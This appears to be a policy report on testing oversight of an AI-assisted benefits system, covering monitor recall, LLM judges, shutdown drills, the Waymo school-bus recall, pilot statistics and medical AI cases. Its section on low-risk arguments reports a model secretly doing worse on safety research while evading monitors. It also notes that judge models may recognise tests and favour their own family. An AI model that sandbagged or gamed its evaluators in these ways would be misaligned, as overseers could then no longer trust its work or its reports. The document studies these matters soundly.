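Estimated recall is 80 percent from the random sample and 90 percent from the planted cases. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference, but both figures could also be right. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of the kinds of fault that the city planted and 40 percent of the kinds that nobody thought of. If the unforeseen kinds make up a fifth of real faults, overall recall is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent. Planted cases are the better way to find out quickly whether an update has broken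 something, but they should not be the city's only evidence for a claim about all faults.

### When the monitor is itself a language model

If the monitor is a language model that reads each file and answers a checklist, someone also has to test its verdicts. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models in this role. They assessed 49 pairs of prompts and responses against five regulatory criteria, and agreed with the annotated answers between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time. Random guessing would have agreed about half the time, because the questions were yes-or-no. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points, and no model was best on every criterion.

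These models are small enough to run on a laptop, and a larger one would probably do better. The city could easily copy the method by having people label a few hundred files, running the judge on them with the questions in several orders, and repeating the test whenever the provider changes the judge's model. If the judge can recognise test files, as some models can, its scores on invented faults will be too high, so the labelled set should include anonymised copies of real failures.

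The city needs separate figures for the judge's recall and false alarms, because raw agreement with auditors is the wrong measure when faults are rare. About one decision in 200 has a processing fault, so a judge that approved every decision would agree with careful auditors 99.5 percent of the time while missing every fault.

Dussert suggests running several judges and sending a case to a person when they disagree, but leaves testing this to later work. This method will miss any fault that all the judges overlook. If two judges each miss 20 percent of faults, both will miss the same fault only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if they always miss the same ones. Related models may well miss similar faults. Dussert cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which language models assessing job applications strongly favoured those written by a model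 from their own family. The model that reads the city's payslips is therefore a poor choice to check those readings, and people should also review a random sample of the files on which all the judges agreed.

### Stopping the system and restoring an earlier version

Article 14 requires a safe stop, which may be a button on the screen. Only a drill can show whether pressing that button stops the system safely.

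*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, separates evidence of the decision, the instruction, the action and the observed effect, which a single log entry often merges. Evidence of one step does not prove that the next occurred. The records from a drill at the city might look like this.

| Time | Kind of evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Decision | A supervisor decides to stop the system |
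| 14:04 | Instruction sent | The control panel reports that it has sent the command |
| 14:05 | Instruction received | The benefits system confirms receipt |
| 14:06 | Action | The benefits system reports that it has stopped |
| 14:50 | Effect | The bank sees the last new hold on a payment |

The system reported that the stop took six minutes, but the bank's records show that it took fifty because 37 holds were already queued. The Abak format therefore distinguishes effects reported by an independent observer from those reported by the software that carried out the action. It records a missing confirmation as missing, rather than as a success or failure. A correctly signed record can still be false. The format is experimental, and its recent integration exercises used synthetic data.

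A rollback drill restores an earlier version of the software. The city's engineers would install scoring model 2.6, check that its fingerprint matches the approved version's, and rerun old cases to confirm that the results match those on file. They should also list every decision that the faulty version influenced, because restoring the software doesn't release money already withheld.

Many organisations begin with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. Gomez and colleagues include the results of such exercises, along with rollback capabilities, in the evidence for an audit of incident response. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop on a Sunday, but it is unlikely to reveal that there are 37 holds in a queue.

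### Timing from failure to correction

Drills and planted cases also measure speed. The city should record when a fault began, when the monitor raised an alarm, when someone responded, when the harm stopped, and when the affected people received what they were owed.

Suppose the wage register starts duplicating payments at 08:00 on a Monday. The monitor raises an alarm at 08:00 on Wednesday, staff stop the system an hour later, and the city pays the applicants the following Wednesday. If the city measured only from the alarm to the stop, it would report a response time of one hour, although some applicants had waited nine days. Planting a fault gives the city an exact starting time, which it often learns only afterwards, if at all, when a fault is real. The city should report its slowest corrections as well as the median.

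### Waymo's software fix and Austin's cameras

A recent case involving Waymo shows how much an outside source of ground truth can add. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, where traffic must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a software fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. After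 what the form calls "successful validation", Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a single media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. That incident also led the Austin school district to review its own recordings. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had not told the district about any violations, but its videos showed 20 since the school year began in August. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so it did not depend on Waymo for evidence.

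The district soon doubted the fix. In a memo of 20 November, it counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November and demanded that the company keep its cars off the roads for about four hours every morning and every afternoon. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those violations do not prove that it had failed. On 24 November, the regulator sent Waymo an email that mentioned 19 documented incidents and asked whether the company would suspend service and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That month the district lent its car park and seven school buses for further tests, and Waymo brought two cars.

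The violations continued, and by 23 January 2026 Austin had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). In one, on 19 December, a Waymo car drove past a bus as a child prepared to cross the street to board it. Another incident followed on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

A test of the software alone could have missed the cause of a failure on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an automated car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The remote assistant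 was part of the control, so a realistic test would have included remote assistants as well as the car.

The counts are consistent with the fix having helped. Austin documented 19 incidents in roughly the first three months of the school year and only four more in the next two months, but those two months included the Christmas holidays, and a fall of that size could be due to chance. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. However, Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause, which the fix would not necessarily have addressed.

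On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator occurred after November 2025. The districts' published counts from last winter do not show this pattern, so the regulator presumably has further reports. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires both a recording and a decision by the police.

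Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States according to Education Week. School Bus Fleet notes that they commit the vast majority of violations in Austin. These figures help in judging whether driverless taxis are safer than other traffic, but they can't show whether Waymo's fix worked. To test that, one would compare Waymo's violations per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus before and after the update. Raw counts could mislead because fleet growth could hide an improvement and a school holiday could be mistaken for one. Waymo's sensors could supply the number of encounters, and the district's cameras the number of violations.

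### Low risk for another reason

A control can have no recorded failures because nothing has seriously challenged it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe because of misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the possible harm. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models and evaluates that monitoring.

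Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They did not think the evidence was strong enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

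This kind of safety can disappear without any change to the controls. A monitor that has been tested only by weak challenges has little record to show that it would work on a more capable model. Developers also can't assume that their monitors will detect subtler problems. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

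### Inside and outside testers

Internal teams have an advantage in testing because they know the software, can test it every week, and can work with confidential data without sending it elsewhere. Frequent testing matters because results go out of date. Gomez and colleagues note that organisations typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a developer could release three new models between audits. They suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

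An organisation that tests its own controls has reasons to judge them favourably. External auditors tend to have more public trust, but they may know too little about a system to see whether a control works in practice, and some also sell consulting services to the companies they audit. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit plan the work and bring in outside specialists, though this takes more coordination.

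An outside tester also needs access. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic also began in October to give six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the analysis they publish.

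Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and only authority that Anthropic could revoke. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator but weaker objections to its findings, since a reviewer that cannot stop a release can still publish an unwelcome conclusion. A more basic problem, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so an auditor may have little to verify.

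The city can avoid that problem by stating its claim in numbers, for example that the monitor catches at least 70 percent of processing faults and that staff stop the system within an hour of a serious alarm. The random sample does not yet support the 70 percent claim, because the true figure could be as low as 53 percent.

Austin's cameras suggest that independent data can matter as much as independent people. Outside reviewers who see only the records a company supplies will struggle to find failures the company never recorded. The city could get independent data from the bank's payment records, the appeals tribunal's decisions and a local advice centre's files. City staff could run the planted cases every month. An outside auditor could draw the random sample, add some planted faults that the staff don't know about, and publish the results without needing the city's permission.

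### Whether live tests endanger the people served

Claimants' groups could reasonably object that testing in live operation means experimenting on people who need the money, but the danger depends on the test. A random review looks at finished decisions, so its main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and one more person reading private files, and the city can correct every fault that the auditors find. A planted application, with the usual safeguards, affects no real applicant's payment. To test a block on outgoing messages, the city can have an agent write to a dummy address that the city owns. The city should never weaken a control on real claims to see what happens.

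Shutdown drills are harder to defend because applications keep arriving, and a two-hour stop on a working day would delay about 100 of them. The city can start with one office, have caseworkers process urgent claims by hand, and name someone who can end the drill early. Finding the queue of 37 holds before a real emergency is well worth a two-hour delay.

An untested control also puts people at risk without their consent. In Austin, they were children on their way to school. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic laws, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars. Waymo could also have tested its remote assistants at no risk to anyone by sending them recorded images of buses with their signals on.

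The city can set its own criteria in advance for suspending and resuming the system's recommendations. For instance, if a planted duplicate gets past the monitor after an update, the system could stop making recommendations on all claims with back payments. Caseworkers could then decide those claims themselves until the provider has fixed the fault and the monitor has passed the test again.

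## What a limited pilot can and cannot show

Suppose every control passes its tests, and the city then uses the benefits system in one district for three months. Caseworkers decide 2,500 applications with its help, and none leads to a serious failure, such as an eviction after a wrongful hold. The council wants to know whether the system is safe for all 100,000 applications a year.

Supporters of pilots argue that no other source of evidence is both real and reasonably safe. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), which drew on workshops with companies and public agencies, recommends introducing AI in stages, with thresholds that a project must meet before each new stage. It calls the early thresholds provisional because an organisation can confirm a system's value only once people use it in their work. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and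 colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

Sceptics reply that a pilot runs under conditions that won't last after it ends. The district probably volunteered. The provider's engineers answer calls within the hour, managers read every complaint, and caseworkers know the council is watching. The next district may have none of these conditions, and its applicants may have more complicated incomes. The weight of this objection depends on the pilot's design and on which findings the city wants to apply elsewhere.

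### What each design can establish

The safest design is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the system processes live inputs but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) used it to test a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On held-out images from the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

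The drop occurred mainly because the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had first suspected the new patients' ages or the side of the affected kidney, but adjusting for these hardly helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 on a second group of new patients. No infant's treatment depended on the faulty predictions.

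Running a model silently also prevents its warnings from changing the outcomes used to test it. If staff acted on a correct warning and prevented the event, the warning would look false. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored a model's predictions of children's lengths of stay for six months, hidden from clinicians, and compared them with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions. But a silent trial cannot measure how people respond to a model's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* lists the absence of automation bias as an advantage of silent running, or shadow mode, in an NHS trial. That absence also meant the trial could not show how much automation bias the tool would cause in use.

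Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked on site whether the outputs were correct. There are no formal guidelines for running such trials.

The city can observe how caseworkers respond to recommendations only if it lets them see some. It could start with one application in 20, so that a fault that would wrongly flag 2,000 people a year at full scale would affect about 100. It could then expand in stages. England's health service similarly expanded its use of a tool for assessing heart disease from no hospitals in March 2018 to 27 within a year and eventually 54. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* used the staged start to examine how results changed as each hospital gained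 experience. But the time from funding to first use varied between hospitals, and those that start early may differ from those that start late. If early starters have better results, the reason may be that they are better run, not that the tool is effective.

Random assignment removes that problem, because chance decides who gets the system. If the city assigned individual applications, however, a caseworker who learned to spot duplicated payments from flagged files would also look for them in the others, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Assigning whole offices avoids this but yields much less information, because files from the same office resemble one another. To estimate how much information remains, statisticians divide the number of files by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of files per office and *ρ* is the correlation between files from the same office.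 With ten offices, 1,000 files in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 files provide about as much information as 910 independent ones.

Stepped introduction, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, combines random assignment with a full rollout. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes a simple example that did not involve AI. Ten hospitals worked as usual for 24 weeks, then adopted a new procedure in random order, one every two weeks. If the city did this with ten offices, a rise in rents halfway through would affect offices with and without the system, so analysts could separate the effect of the rent increase from that of the system.

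*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial across Brazil, adds that sites accept this design more readily because all of them eventually get the tool. But once the last site has started, no site without the tool is left for comparison, and the fixed schedule creates pressure to continue even if the first sites do badly. The design also takes time. Four South Korean hospitals finished a 12-month stepped trial of a cardiac arrest warning system in March 2026, and *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* gives 2027 as the expected date for submitting the first results. A developer may have replaced the model by then.

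| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Accuracy on live inputs; broken data connections | How people respond, and what happens to applicants |
| Release to a small share | Overrides, complaints and faults, with limited harm | Whether the system caused a change in results |
| Staged release | Whether problems appear as volume grows | Whether early and late sites differ for other reasons |
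| Random assignment | The system's effect in the places that took part | Its effect in other places, or at a higher volume |
| Stepped introduction in random order | The effect, separated from changes over time | Effects that appear after the last site has started |

### What a clean record proves

The district's 2,500 applications without a serious failure are good news, but they allow a surprisingly high failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

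- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small

By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 2,500 clean cases is 3 ÷ 2,500, or 1 in 833. A rate that high would mean 120 serious failures a year across the city. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the city needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take a district with 10,000 applications a year three years to supply.

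The true number of failures could be zero, so the limit is not a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can make events nobody has observed look more common than they are. The guide also applies the rule to subgroups. If 5 percent of the 30,000 applicants are seasonal workers, the city has only 1,500 clean cases for them and can rule out only rates above 1 in 500.

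The calculation also assumes the city would notice every serious failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. If the city learned of only 80 percent of evictions caused by wrongful holds, it would need 37,500 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. Evictions can take months, so an application from the last week of the pilot cannot yet be counted as clean.

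Independence is the least realistic assumption. When the wage register starts duplicating payments, it affects hundreds of applicants at once. If serious failures mostly follow software updates, the city should count updates instead of applications. After ten updates without a serious failure, the chance that the next one causes one could still be as high as 26 percent. (With so few trials the shortcut 3 ÷ *n* is too rough, so this figure comes from solving the first equation exactly.)

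A city can also get a clean record by trying repeatedly. Suppose it resets the count to zero after each failure, installs a repair that changes nothing, and continues until it has 30,000 clean cases in a row. It will eventually succeed even if the true failure rate is well above 1 in 10,000. If it keeps the failure in the count, one failure in 30,000 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300. The city then needs about 47,000 cases in total, with only that one failure, to bring the limit back down to 1 in 10,000.

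### Predicting the next site

Less serious errors are common enough to count, and for them the main uncertainty is how much sites differ. Suppose the city runs the system in four districts, and large audits find error rates of 2, 3, 4 and 7 percent. The average is 4 percent, and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 2.16 points. A rough 95 percent prediction for a fifth district is

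average ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1 ÷ number of sites)

For four sites, *t* is 3.18. This multiplier is large because four results give only a rough estimate of the true spread. The prediction is 4 ± 7.7 percent, so the fifth district's error rate could be as high as about 12 percent, three times the average. The lower end should be read as zero because an error rate can't be negative.

Auditing more files in the same four districts would hardly help, because the districts really differ. Adding districts would help more. With 20 districts and the same spread, the upper end would be 8.6 percent. It would never fall to 4 percent, however many districts took part, because some districts will always be worse than average.

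This prediction treats the fifth district as a random draw from the same population as the first four. If the first four volunteered because they had modern software, the prediction is too optimistic. It also assumes that district error rates follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only four numbers. Repeating the calculation on the logarithms of the rates, which rules out negative values, gives a range from 0.6 to 23 percent. The choice of curve nearly doubles the upper limit, so the city should treat 12 percent as a reason to test in the fifth district and not as the highest rate it could find there.

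### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a model that performed worse than expected in new places comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

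Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 1,709 (67 percent) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. It caught only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

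Much of the difference came from how each evaluation defined success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after doctors had acted. A hospital that repeated Epic's test on its own patients with the same labels could have got a reassuring result.

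A later study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that the model's performance also depended on the hospital, and was worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A pilot at a hospital with healthier patients would have made the model look better than it was at the hospitals that most needed help.

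In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital could adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems immediately after they introduced the new version. The old version kept running silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four health systems.

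| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because an early blood count was missing | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The sites differed widely even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. For a fifth health system, the prediction formula gives a range from almost zero to 42 percent for the share of flagged patients who would develop sepsis. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, and Wong and colleagues sensibly advise each hospital to run its own test.

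The table's last row shows another way a result can depend on local routines. The model is unreliable in the first hour if a blood count is missing, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share caught at Michigan from 60 to about 42 percent. The share might fall further at a hospital with a slower laboratory.

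The study may also slightly overstate the new version's performance, because that version's alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large overstatement less likely. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have resolved the question, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

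Pilot results sometimes generalise to new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built by Duke Health, in four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. But all of the new sites were emergency departments, and Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on the wards.

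Even within one hospital, the choice of department for a pilot matters. In the hospital studied in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 46 percent of sepsis alarms arose outside the emergency department. Of the patients with alarms in intensive care, 24.8 percent died, compared with 10.4 percent of emergency patients. A pilot in the emergency department alone would have left out the patients at greatest risk.

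### A stethoscope that many doctors stopped using

Even an accurate tool can have no effect if people don't use it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and checks for three heart conditions.

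After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95 percent confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.02). An increase of more than about 2 percent is therefore unlikely. Yet patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients who were not, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

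A pilot that compared only examined and unexamined patients would have appeared successful, but doctors probably choose to examine patients who already seem ill. Randomly assigning practices avoided that error, but it could not show whether the device would help if everyone used it, because few did. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, fewer than 2 per 100, so even an excellent device could hardly have changed the overall result.

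The British Heart Foundation reports that after 12 months, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or were using it infrequently. One of the researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, explained that the device added steps to routine care and connected poorly with patient records. A three-month pilot in a few enthusiastic practices would probably have missed the decline.

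*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviews 54 randomised trials, of which 74 percent pointed towards a benefit, including ten of the 14 trials of prediction and decision-support tools. In the other four, the tool often interrupted clinicians with an alert that required a response. One of these tools found many more possible missing diagnoses than usual practice, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

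### Findings that carry over and findings that often don't

Pilots are most reliable at finding design defects. If the district's investigators discover that the log has no field for the register extract, the field will also be missing in every other district with the same software. The same is true of an alarm that goes to an unused mailbox, or a screen that shows only the total income and hides the duplicate line. One example is enough to prove that such a defect exists, so it matters little that the pilot was small or its staff unusually keen.

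*Bridging the Gap* describes a typical case from the emergency department of a Canadian hospital. Patients answered questions on a tablet, and an AI system summarised their complaints for the doctor. The system was poorly connected to the hospital's other software, so staff had to print the summaries and hand them over, and they did not always do so. Any department with a similarly poor connection could expect the same problem, whatever its patients were like.

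If a pilot finds no broken alarm, that is only weak evidence that the alarms work elsewhere. Another district with older payment software may still have a broken one. In Kwong and colleagues' study, the repaired model worked on later patients at the same hospital, but the fault could return at a hospital that saves its images differently.

Failure rates transfer less well because they depend on the mix of cases. The city can correct for part of this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the new district's applicants. With the group error rates from the earlier input drift example, the overall error rate would be 7.8 percent instead of 5 in a district where 40 percent of applicants have several jobs and the other two groups make up 30 percent each. The correction works only if each group's rate stays the same in the new district, which it won't if employers there report wages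 late.

Subgroup results from a pilot often rest on far too few cases to be reliable. Kwong and colleagues report that in their second silent trial the model caught every blocked kidney among girls, with a confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent, but there were only six such kidneys. Even if the six were independent, a model that misses 39 percent of blocked kidneys in girls would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all six.

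Caseworkers may also check the system's recommendations less carefully once managers stop watching and a year of mostly correct results has given them less reason to check. A longer pilot would capture some of this decline, but there is little published evidence on what happens after a pilot ends. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after development, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

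### Ten times the alarms

Higher workload is the most predictable change as a system's use grows, yet the increase may not show up at all in a small pilot. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to expand human monitoring as fast as a system's use, and Rao and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the work.

The number of alarms each reviewer receives is

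applications per day × share that raise an alarm ÷ number of reviewers

In the pilot district, the system screens 40 applications a day and flags 10 percent of them. Suppose two specialist reviewers each have six hours a day to check these flags, and a careful check takes 30 minutes. The table shows what happens when the system goes city-wide.

| | Pilot, 2 reviewers | City-wide, 2 reviewers | City-wide, 4 reviewers | City-wide, 20 reviewers |
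|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per day | 40 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Alarms per day | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alarms per reviewer | 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Minutes available per alarm | 180 | 18 | 36 | 180 |

In the pilot, the two reviewers have six times as long as they need for each alarm. If the caseload grows tenfold and the city adds no reviewers, they have 18 minutes for each 30-minute review. If they still take 30 minutes, they finish 24 of the day's 40 alarms, and the backlog grows by 16 a day, or 320 in a month of 20 working days. If they rush to finish all 40, no backlog appears in the statistics, but each alarm gets a shorter review than the one the city tested.

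Four reviewers can handle 48 alarms a day. A fault in the wage register that wrongly flagged 2,000 more people a year would add eight alarms a day and use up all the reviewers' spare time. The queue would then grow whenever a reviewer was ill or applications rose on a busy Monday, so oversight would be weakest when the system was making the most mistakes.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* mentions an earlier attempt with a simpler alert. The hospital had overestimated that alert's accuracy, and the first rollout produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. Epic's second sepsis model could cause similar trouble. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduces the number of alerts,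 but it doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

A city could avoid hiring by letting a language model check the easier alarms. That may be reasonable, but the pilot would not have tested this new control, so it would need its own test. Raising the score cut-off would also reduce the number of alarms, but the system would miss more people who are not entitled.

It is better to test the reviewers at the planned volume before the expansion. Suppose the city plans to have four reviewers who each receive ten alarms a day. During the pilot, it could give each of its two reviewers the usual two live alarms plus eight closed files with known answers, formatted to look like live ones and with the same safeguards as planted cases. Live files would have priority, so that no applicant waited longer because of the test. If a quarter of the closed files contained wrong flags, the two reviewers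 would see 160 wrong flags in eight weeks. That is enough to estimate their recall to within about six percentage points if it is near 80 percent.

The city should compare this figure with the reviewers' recall at two alarms a day. If recall drops from 80 to 50 percent, the city knows that four reviewers are too few, even though each has enough time according to the staffing calculation. The test should last the full eight weeks, because most people can work through ten difficult files a day for a week.

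## From pilot to wider deployment: Amsterdam, Utah and the rules for expansion

Two governments have run pilots much like the one the hypothetical city is planning. Amsterdam tested a model that screened welfare applications, then dropped it. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions and has since approved more pilots of the same kind.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city built Smart Check to take over the first screening. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, the aims were to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better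 than caseworkers.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each fact adds to a score. It used 15 facts about matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background, though some could act as substitutes for that information. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

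Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own screening had different biases. They wrongly selected women more often than men, and apparently selected foreigners less often than Dutch citizens.

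Whether a model counts as fair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
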